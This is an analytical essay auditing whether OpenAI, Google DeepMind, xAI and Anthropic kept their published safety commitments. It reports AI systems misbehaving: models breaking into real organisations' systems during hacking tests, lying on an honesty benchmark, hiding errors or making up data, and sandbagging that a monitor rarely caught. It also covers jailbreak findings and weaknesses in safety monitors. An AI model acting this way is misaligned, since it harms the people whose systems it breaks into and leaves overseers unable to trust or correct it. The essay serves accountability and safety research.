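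The test is also narrower than what OpenAI set out to study. It measures whether the model replies suitably, not whether people become dependent after talking to it for months. OpenAI estimated in October that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With around 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people.

One finding from the 2024 survey could have been useful sooner. Heavy users reported slightly more distress than other users when the model's voice or personality changed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many people complained. The difference was too small to predict a protest that large, but it was a reason to consult attached users before removing the model.

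### The promise to rethink tests of persuasion

OpenAI announced its other study in the deep research card of February 2025. Its safety framework at the time listed persuasion as one of four dangerous abilities, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and acting autonomously. OpenAI rated each model for persuasion, and a high enough rating could block its release.

OpenAI had tried several ways of measuring persuasion. For GPT-4o, it ran experiments with people that compared the model's political articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the humans in three of twelve comparisons, just enough for a medium rating. In a separate voice experiment with more than 3,800 participants, the model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips by humans, and its live conversations 65% as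 much as conversations with humans. When OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later, the effects were close to zero.

For deep research, OpenAI used three cheaper tests.

| Test | How it works | Result for deep research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChangeMyView | People rate arguments by the model and by humans against opinions posted on a Reddit forum. | The model's argument beat a randomly chosen human one roughly 80% to 90% of the time. |
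| MakeMePay | The model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has $100 to spend. | It received a payment in 36% of conversations. |
| MakeMeSay | The model tries to make GPT-4o say a secret word without guessing what the word is. | It won 24% of the time, compared with 62% for OpenAI's smaller o3-mini. |

None of these tests measures whether a real person changed their mind. In the first, people only grade arguments, and in the other two the target is another AI model. OpenAI acknowledged that real-world persuasion also depends on how content is personalised, how widely it spreads and how people encounter it over time. The influence operations it had detected on its own platform often involved "repeated exposure or emotional reliance". OpenAI therefore said it was reconsidering its approach in order to assess these risks better.

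In the first published version of the card, OpenAI said that while this review was under way, it would offer the model only in ChatGPT and not through its API, which lets other developers build the model into their own software. After the news site TechCrunch reported the restriction, OpenAI reworded the passage and said the original had wrongly linked its work on persuasion to its plans for the API.

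Some evidence supports that explanation. Two days after publishing the deep research card, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 through the API, although it had also rated that model medium for persuasion. A medium rating evidently didn't rule out an API release. But the way OpenAI offered deep research did affect its risk assessment. OpenAI argued in the card that the model was a poor tool for mass persuasion because it was slow, needed a lot of computing power and had low usage limits, which a company can relax when it opens a model to developers.

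### Persuasion leaves the framework and partly returns

In April 2025, seven weeks after the deep research card, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle the risk through its usage rules, including restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring for misuse. Shyam Krishna, a research leader at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk, and that it remained to be seen how this would work in areas such as politics.

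The new framework took effect immediately. When OpenAI released o3 that April, it noted that the model's system card was its first under the framework. The card had no persuasion rating, so readers could not compare o3 on persuasion with the early version used for deep research, which had been rated medium.

OpenAI made deep research available through its API in June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reported that developers could use versions based on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and that the system could notify a developer's software when a task was finished. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, says the models can combine hundreds of sources into one report. These features help with ordinary research, but they also make it easier to run many tasks unattended. OpenAI had argued that deep research posed little risk of mass persuasion partly because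 it was slow and its use was limited, but by the time of the API release the company no longer had a persuasion rating to update.

In May 2026, OpenAI again listed persuasion as a risk, now called "harmful manipulation". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, includes harmful manipulation among four severe risks. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion. The EU's code of practice requires companies to consider harmful manipulation, so OpenAI probably added it more because of regulation than because of the review it announced in 2025. OpenAI also said that its approach to the most serious risks was still based on the Preparedness Framework, from which it had removed persuasion a year earlier.

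OpenAI covers manipulation in much less detail than the other three risks. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, it describes three tiers of increasing ability, with examples of what a model at each tier could do, but it defines no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" because the risk area is so new, and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. This is odd because OpenAI was already rating the risk in 2024, when it measured the effect of GPT-4o on thousands of people.

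OpenAI makes a serious argument that monitoring after release may be a better defence than testing before it. An influence operation depends on fake accounts, money and access to an audience as well as on convincing text, and a laboratory test can't capture all of that. Monitoring can show how people actually use a model. If most leading models already argue better than most people on Reddit, another high score on the same test may also add little.

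But monitoring starts only once people are using the model, and outsiders can't see most of it. A published rating let outsiders compare one model with the next. It also gave OpenAI a rule for withholding a model that became too persuasive. Under the 2026 framework, OpenAI still says it won't release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but the framework has no tiers for manipulation, so outsiders can't tell how much manipulation would be unacceptable. OpenAI could have kept a rough test alongside its monitoring while it worked on a better test.

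### What verdict does the persuasion promise deserve?

The best code is **changed**, because OpenAI replaced a plan to improve its assessment with a decision to rely mainly on usage rules and monitoring, and announced that decision publicly. Taken literally, OpenAI promised only to reconsider its approach, which it did within two months. But the stated purpose was "to better assess real-world persuasion risks", and 15 months later the company still described its method as being at an early stage.

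The sentence about the API needs its own entry. If the audit counts the version that was online on release day, the auditor would code the sentence as **dropped**, because OpenAI deleted the restriction from a later version. The auditor should record OpenAI's explanation next to the code. If the sentence was a drafting error, OpenAI never meant to make the promise and corrected it before developers could have relied on it for long. The deletion would then be much less serious than the loss of the persuasion rating, which affected every later model.

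A copy of the card's PDF stored in October 2025 still has its original date of February 25, but its section on persuasion contains the reworded text, which does not mention the API. The OpenAI web page for the card has the same wording.

The web page and the PDF also show different tables after the same introductory sentence. The PDF's table, the first in the document, lists the risks of deep research, such as hidden instructions in web pages, and the protections against each one. The web page's table lists the three categories in the later Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It omits persuasion, although further down the page OpenAI still describes it as one of four categories and rates the model medium. OpenAI's summary page for the card also shows the medium rating. The mismatch could be a mistake made when someone moved the card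 to a new website, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI meant to hide the old rating. But a reader who looked only at the table could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had never assessed deep research for persuasion.

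## Were the promised safeguards put into the products?

OpenAI warned about biological weapons in the same system card in which it promised to rethink its persuasion tests. It acted on the warning within five months and let outsiders attack the new protections before release, which makes its follow-through easier to trace here than for most promises.

### From a warning about biology to working protections

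In February 2025, OpenAI rated deep research a medium risk for biological and chemical weapons because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The rating would have been high if the model could meaningfully help novices, and OpenAI expected its models to reach that threshold soon. It promised to invest more in safeguards but didn't specify which ones or set a date. The natural deadline was the release of the first model to reach the threshold.

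OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability. It reasoned that several small improvements can together bring a model to that threshold even if none looks decisive alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from releasing a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

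OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons, and to give only general answers about research that could serve both medicine and weapons. It then added two automated checks on all of the product's traffic. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts, bans people who seek help with weapons, and in extreme cases may report them to the police. A separate team fixes weaknesses found after release.

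No single layer was very strong. The trained model alone responded safely to 88% of hard prompts written by experts, compared with 78% for OpenAI's earlier o4-mini. The reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult test set, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI justified the release by arguing that an attacker would have to get past every layer repeatedly, over weeks or months, without losing their account.

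Outside testers found weaknesses in early versions of ChatGPT agent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks, each a single method that works on many forbidden requests. OpenAI had given the institute information that ordinary attackers lack, including the text of OpenAI's policies, and patched all seven. The research group FAR.AI tested the system for 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses, which let attackers past some layers of protection but not all. It warned that the protections relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure. Even so, FAR.AI judged ChatGPT agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

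OpenAI also hired people without a biology background to take two one-hour quizzes on biological threats, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On one topic, they averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, and it found none. Later in the card, OpenAI cited this result as evidence that people were unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge piece by piece. The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion, because it could have missed a moderate benefit and because an hour-long quiz is very different from the months of persistent questioning that OpenAI itself considered the main threat.

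The promise to strengthen safeguards should still be coded as **kept**, because the protections were in the product on release day and independent groups had tested them with attacks. The main weakness in the evidence is that OpenAI wrote the published summary of those attacks. OpenAI also planned to give the institute the patched system for another round, but the card came out before there were any results.

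OpenAI also promised in the ChatGPT agent card to build a programme that would give vetted biologists a less restricted model. Its September 2026 Astra card describes such a programme for approved organisations, so this promise was **kept** too. If the deadline is taken to be one year, ruling out "kept late" would require the programme's opening date.

Google DeepMind builds this sort of early warning into its safety framework. It sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability so that work on protections can begin before a model reaches that level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the dangerous level. In response, Google DeepMind said in the model card that it planned to test this ability more often and speed up its mitigations.

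That second promise is much harder to check than OpenAI's. An outsider would need both the original schedule and the new one to know whether Google DeepMind accelerated its mitigations, and companies rarely publish either, so the fairest code is **no public evidence**. Google DeepMind could have made the promise checkable by naming one protection it would have in place before any model reached the dangerous level.

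### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI again issued a warning and then responded to it in cybersecurity. In its late 2025 card for the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon reach the High threshold for cyberattacks. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that category. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but said that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

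The argument that followed was about which safeguards those were. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework lists strong security controls, protections against misuse before external release, and protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model acts against its instructions, for example by deceiving staff or evading their monitoring. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had pointed out that cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating triggers this last requirement. It also called the framework a weak commitment because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

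The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment protections in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that this reading was wrong, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said that it had clarified its intent in the model's card, and that the extra protections apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing it.

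Gallagher sees this as evading the rules. OpenAI announced the safeguards in the card's introduction, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Gallagher adds that OpenAI's defence depended on autonomy, which OpenAI said it had no robust test for.

Both readings have some basis in the text. The framework describes each category in a table with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear only in the risk column, so on a plain reading the critics are right. But OpenAI can fairly argue that each safeguard is meant for the risk beside it and is unnecessary where that risk can't arise. A second passage, on long-range autonomy, is also ambiguous. In it, OpenAI calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category, which could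 mean every such model or only those that also have long-range autonomy.

An outside test partly supports OpenAI's factual claim. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex could not complete any of the company's long attack scenarios. The model often made partial progress, then lost track of what it was doing or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. It probably could not have run a long attack on OpenAI's own systems.

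Even so, OpenAI treated two similar doubts in opposite ways. It could not prove that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it assumed so anyway. It also had no robust test to prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy, yet it assumed that the model did lack it, which was more convenient. OpenAI published its clarification of the rule together with the model that had triggered it. A conditional commitment doesn't constrain a company much if the company can decide what the condition means on the day it is met.

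This case needs two entries. OpenAI **kept** its commitment to apply misuse protections, as far as its card shows. It **partly kept** the misalignment commitment on the published wording, since it described some measures but conceded that they might seem to fall short. Anyone who accepts OpenAI's reading would code that commitment as not yet due. Outsiders can't see how widely OpenAI's staff used the model, so they can't tell whether its internal deployment was "large-scale". The following month, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking included a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment.

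### xAI's limit on lying

A numerical limit should prevent this kind of argument. In its safety framework, which it published late, xAI set a limit of 50% on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. MASK uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes. It then gives the model a reason to say something else, such as a role in which the truth is awkward, and checks whether its answer contradicts that belief, so an honest mistake doesn't count as a lie.

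Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, lied in 71.9% of cases on MASK, which is above xAI's limit, and xAI released it anyway. xAI replied that the limit did not suit a coding model. That objection has some merit, because few of the situations in MASK resemble programming. But xAI had set the limit without an exception for coding models, and honesty matters in programming too, because a model that falsely reports that its program passed every test can do real damage. For this release, xAI **dropped** the commitment. It could have avoided that verdict by publishing an exception, with its reasons and a more suitable test, before the release.

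Grok 4.1 Thinking later came in just under the limit, so xAI **kept** the commitment for that model. A precise limit makes a promise easy to check, but it can still be far too lenient. A model can lie in almost half of this test's cases and still pass, so the result is not very reassuring.

### What OpenAI did when Astra became Critical

Critical is the top level in OpenAI's framework. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later.

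| What OpenAI wrote in April 2025 | What it reported in 2026 | Outcome code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level | It paused Astra work that did not meet new, stricter controls, and continued some of the rest. | Partly kept |
| Protect such a model during development, whatever the plans for release | It isolated test environments, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored Astra whenever it used tools. | Kept |
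| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation) | It announced a rewrite on August 18, then rated Astra Critical under the existing thresholds. | Kept late at best |
| Release only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Its internal advisory group and its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. | Kept, on OpenAI's own judgement |

The first row is the most contentious. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown, but the word in the framework is "halt". The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable standards, and the company announced stricter controls on the same day as the warning, so it can reasonably answer that work meeting those controls could continue.

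The timing makes that answer less convincing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, says the company had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the previous weeks. This suggests that OpenAI was still developing the standards during some of Astra's training. OpenAI has published only an outline of them, so outsiders can't compare them with what a Critical model needs.

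OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in training its latest models, but this was not the promised halt. According to its September account, the pause followed a separate incident in which its models broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Many other Astra tasks were still on hold in mid-August because they did not yet meet the stricter controls.

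A complete halt might have been a mistake because it could have delayed the evidence OpenAI needed to make the model safer. OpenAI used smaller training runs to test its safeguards, and it moved safety research into the secure environments first. But the risk of delay is an argument for having written a different rule in 2025, one that allowed safety work to continue and specified who could approve it.

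OpenAI's response took substantial resources, which is some evidence that it was serious. The company estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI also chose the stricter rating, Critical, for Astra when the outside evidence was mixed. Irregular found that Astra solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none in the same series of tests. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break into a widely used browser and take control of a hardened operating system without their guidance. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer Irregular's more cautious result, but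 didn't use it to justify a lower rating.

OpenAI did less well on updating the framework itself, which it had expected to do before it had a Critical model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewrite was in progress only once models were approaching or reaching that level. The order matters because a company can set a demanding standard more freely before it has a finished model that must meet it. When OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards, it was deciding within the same few weeks what counted as sufficient and whether to release its most capable model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI also published no rating for Astra under the separate risk tiers in its governance framework.

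### How a safeguard can be present and still too weak

The Hugging Face incident shows how a working safeguard can fail to prevent harm because it isn't applied where it is needed. OpenAI's models compromised the site's systems during an internal hacking test. After testing the case again, OpenAI concluded that the protections in its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied its monitoring to every internal run in which a model used tools. A customer could have confirmed that the products had safeguards without learning about the gap in internal monitoring.

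A safeguard can also be too weak for a determined attacker. For the Astra card, OpenAI tested several models on prompts that attacking programs had written to defeat earlier models. With the other protections switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. Sol's figure is low partly because the prompts were designed to beat models like it, so it doesn't describe ordinary use. But Sol was already on the market, and its training to refuse such requests gave little protection against these attacks by itself.

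Continued work on a safeguard does not make every new product safer. In the deep research card, OpenAI said it was still investing in resistance to hidden instructions in web pages, and it kept that promise. But five months later, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak private information, compared with 75% for a version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier web-browsing tool. ChatGPT agent did better than Operator on some other tests, and OpenAI added protections outside the model, such as asking users to confirm important actions.

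OpenAI acknowledges limits in Astra's misalignment monitoring. The monitor runs alongside the model's work, so Astra can do harm before the monitor steps in, and on some connections the monitor can't stop a task automatically. OpenAI also instructed Astra to do badly on tests on purpose and hide it. In a coding test, the first layer of the monitoring system caught this only 2.1% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this of its own accord, though it has not shown that Astra would try. The result does show that a company can deploy a monitor everywhere it promised and still miss the behaviour it most needs to catch.

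An auditor therefore needs different evidence for each claim. Release notes or a user's own experience can show that a safeguard exists. To show that it covers the right places, a company has to list where it applies and where it doesn't, including inside the company. Strength is harder to establish because skilled people have to attack the complete system, in the version customers will use, and again after the company fixes what they found.

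The tests of Astra met some of these conditions. Four private organisations, with more information than ordinary users have, looked for ways around its safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's automated searches found new ways to get help with writing attacks, and the company added protections against them. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had too little time to finish testing whether Astra could do so during long tasks.

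The more thoroughly testers search, the more informative it is when they find no weaknesses. Readers know that FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent, which helps them judge the group's favourable verdict. OpenAI did not say how long the four organisations that tested Astra spent on it.

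## Did monitoring and reporting continue as promised?

A safety test before release produces a result on a known date, but monitoring after release may produce nothing that outsiders can see, because the company does it on its own systems, using conversations it can't publish. When a company announces little or nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it monitored carefully and found no serious misuse or stopped monitoring without saying so.

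Monitoring pledges are the hardest commitments to check, and they have no end date. An auditor can usually check only whether the company published the reports it promised. Those reports have dates, and the most basic one is the system card.

### System cards that came late

In 2023, Google, OpenAI and Meta were among the companies that promised the White House that they would publish a report on every major public release more powerful than existing models. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told them on April 2 that a model card was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published it when their article appeared in Fortune a week later. Google published a card afterwards, so it kept the commitment, but late.

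The companies agreed that their reports would include the results of adversarial tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". Readers need those results when deployment starts, although the White House text sets no deadline for the reports. Google told Fortune that it had finished its testing before the release, so it seems to have had the results but not yet written them up or cleared them for publication.

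Fortune also asked Google whether government testers in Britain or the United States had examined the model, and Google did not answer. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google had promised to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments. Not answering a reporter doesn't break that promise, since Google could explain this elsewhere, but a model card on release day would have been the obvious place.

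OpenAI launched deep research on February 2, 2025, for ChatGPT subscribers paying $200 a month, also without a system card. The tool ran on an early version of o3, which had no card of its own yet. *We're in Deep Research*, a review of the tool, includes a statement OpenAI supplied on request, saying it would publish its safety findings "in a system card when we widen access to Plus users". OpenAI published the card on February 25, the day it began to open the tool to Plus users, who pay much less.

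OpenAI therefore **kept** the promise in that statement. It **kept** the broader White House commitment 23 days **late** if the February 2 launch was a public release. According to the review, OpenAI thought it had to publish only when a new model reached Plus users, free users or developers. OpenAI had some grounds for treating the first launch as limited, because subscribers could make only 100 requests a month and it had already tested the model and rated it a medium risk. But anyone could buy access for $200, and the high price didn't make the launch private. If companies can decide which launches count as limited, they can delay the date their reports are due.

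Meta published a safety report for Llama 4, but Nolan and Kahn noted that critics complained it was short and lacked detail. The White House commitment lists what a report must cover, including safety evaluations, significant limitations and effects on fairness and bias, so publishing one isn't enough to satisfy it. The most likely code is **partly kept**, but an auditor should have low confidence in it until someone has compared the report with that list item by item.

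xAI's late paper was its safety framework. The Seoul pledge required one by February 2025, and xAI did publish a draft that month, but Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders. The more complete version came in August, six months after the deadline, so the code is **kept late**. An auditor who only asked whether a document existed on the due date would have marked the promise as kept on time. The delay also had a practical effect: until August, xAI had no published limit on lying against which anyone could compare its models.

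Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that companies that can't meet even these basic commitments are releasing models too quickly. He is probably right about Google and OpenAI, which both launched models before publishing test results they already had. His criticism fits xAI less well, because its framework was not tied to any one release and the company had nine months from the Seoul summit to write it.

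### Testing again after an upgrade

Companies keep improving their models after publishing the model cards. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

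The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that they supported the release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed seven days later, with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that people had used the new model for a week while Google cited the evaluation of its predecessor.

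Google's first reply, even if accurate, didn't settle whether new tests were needed, because under the framework that depends on how much better the system performs, whichever model it runs on. Google wrote the rule so that a large gain would prompt a check for new dangers, and a score that more than doubles looks like a large gain. That is a reason to run new tests, even though Google could answer that the two scores aren't a fair comparison, because Deep Think uses more computing power per question than the ordinary model, and that a set of puzzles reveals little about biology or cyberattacks.

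Google's second reply is not specific enough to be a good answer. "Safety evaluations" can mean the framework's tests for dangerous abilities or routine tests for offensive answers, and Google did not say which tests it meant or what the results were. The code for retesting before launch is **no public evidence**. If Gallagher's inference is correct, the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro covered the model behind Deep Think, and Google reported on it a week late. Google could settle most of this by stating which model Deep Think ran on that week.

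### Incident reports, and how hard the company looked

Companies promised to keep publishing some reports. In 2025 OpenAI opened a safety evaluations hub, a web page for its test results. To check whether the company kept it current, an auditor needs to compare stored copies of the page with the release dates of new models. The change log on the Astra card is more useful to an outsider because it dates each revision.

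In September 2026, OpenAI went further and introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. It disclosed six incidents, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). In some, models hid errors or made up data. The scheme has started, but whether OpenAI keeps it going can't be judged until next year, so the continuing part of the promise is **not yet due**.

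Six incidents could be a large or tiny share of what happened inside OpenAI. To judge the list, readers need to know how hard the company looked for incidents. Anthropic's disclosures from the same summer show how much this matters.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

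Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic's first count was wrong, even though the company had chosen to report publicly and so had good reason to get it right. It found the error while preparing material for an outside reviewer, before the reviewer had seen any of it. The second count is much more convincing because readers know how large the search was. Its main weakness is that one Claude model judged the conduct of other Claude models and might have overlooked the same things they did.

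In the same post, on September 9, Anthropic said it also planned to assess transcripts from a hacking exercise involving Claude Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute had reported in August that the model went beyond the exercise's limits in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions in those runs affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on October 23, the same day the institute published its own report.

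Anthropic **kept** this promise within 44 days, although it had written only "we plan to" and set no deadline. The task was well defined because it covered a known set of transcripts from one exercise. The institute had already made the incident public and was writing its own account, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had said nothing.

### The timetable for Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and actions up to a coverage date, and the company must publish it within 30 days of that date. The series grew out of a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were practising for possible future obligations under the policy.

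| Report | Published | Time since the previous report | METR's reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot report | October 28, 2025 | – | Same day |
| First regular report | February 24, 2026 | About four months | May 8, on automated research |
| Second regular report | August 14, 2026 | Five months and three weeks | October 20, on misalignment; November 5, on automated research |
| Third regular report | Due by February 14, 2027 | – | – |

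Anthropic met the deadline for its regular report in August with ten days to spare. It only just met the 30-day limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the coverage date as July 15, exactly 30 days before publication. Anthropic used nearly all the time it had in both cases, which suggests that the deadlines influenced when it published. However, it has completed only one interval between regular reports, so this is weak evidence of a habit.

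The policy also requires that when a risk report describes monitoring or another protection, Anthropic either keep its later practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". This rule is unusually useful because outsiders can't observe the monitoring themselves but can at least look for reported changes.

Several lapses were reported in August. The Next Web thought the most serious was that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats over eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the report, Mowshowitz also picked out a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources worked without monitoring or restrictions.

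Anthropic only **partly kept** the commitment in its policy to maintain or improve its protections against weapons misuse, which include these filters. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, so how much danger the gap created depends on who the contractors were and how well Anthropic had vetted them. Anthropic **kept** its separate promise to report deviations. Without that report, outsiders would probably never have heard of either lapse.

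A crude audit would give Anthropic a worse score on its safeguards because it admitted a gap, while a rival with a similar gap and no rule requiring disclosure would at worst be rated "no public evidence". An auditor should therefore credit the admission separately.

### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic wrote these admissions itself, but METR has been able to check some of its claims against material that the public can't see. For the pilot report, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Two months later, it found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes to the public text, and METR published a second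 review that took them into account.

The October 20 review covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model with wide access would work against the people using it. Anthropic had just raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their judgement only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to remove any passage or block the whole review, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes to the wording and methods after comments from Anthropic, but says it changed none of its conclusions.

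METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but METR reached that conclusion in a different way.

In the August report, Anthropic supports its estimate with several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that undetected severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. If all three hold, the company has some room for error, because one can fail without the risk becoming high.

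METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. On METR's reading, the risk estimate depends mostly on the models' limited abilities, a reason that is likely to weaken with each new model.

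METR's access made the clearest difference on monitoring. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic had already acknowledged in the public report that its monitoring did not cover all use of AI agents, and said it had withheld specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data. The blog adds that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

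The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who read the public report carefully and noticed every caveat could have formed too favourable a view.

Anthropic had a sound reason for the omissions, because a list of ways around a monitor would help an attacker, and perhaps a future model that had read it. But whatever the motive, withholding mainly weaknesses makes the public report more reassuring than the full one. Readers can partly correct for this by assuming redacted passages about security contain bad news, but they can't know how bad. METR could at least tell them that the news was bad enough to change its mind.

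Under the wording of its policy, Anthropic **kept** its commitment to describe its monitoring practices in its risk reports, since the policy permits redactions for public safety. This doesn't show whether the monitoring itself was good enough. METR's October review doesn't fully show that either, because METR read Anthropic's description of the system and did not inspect the system for that review.

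### More access for METR, less evidence for the public

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. According to a Japanese news report, Anthropic kept no veto over their published risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The arrangement removed the main limits on the October review, though it was not a response to METR's criticisms, which came out five days later.

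The first results came on November 5 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems start to greatly speed up the development of their successors.

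In a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

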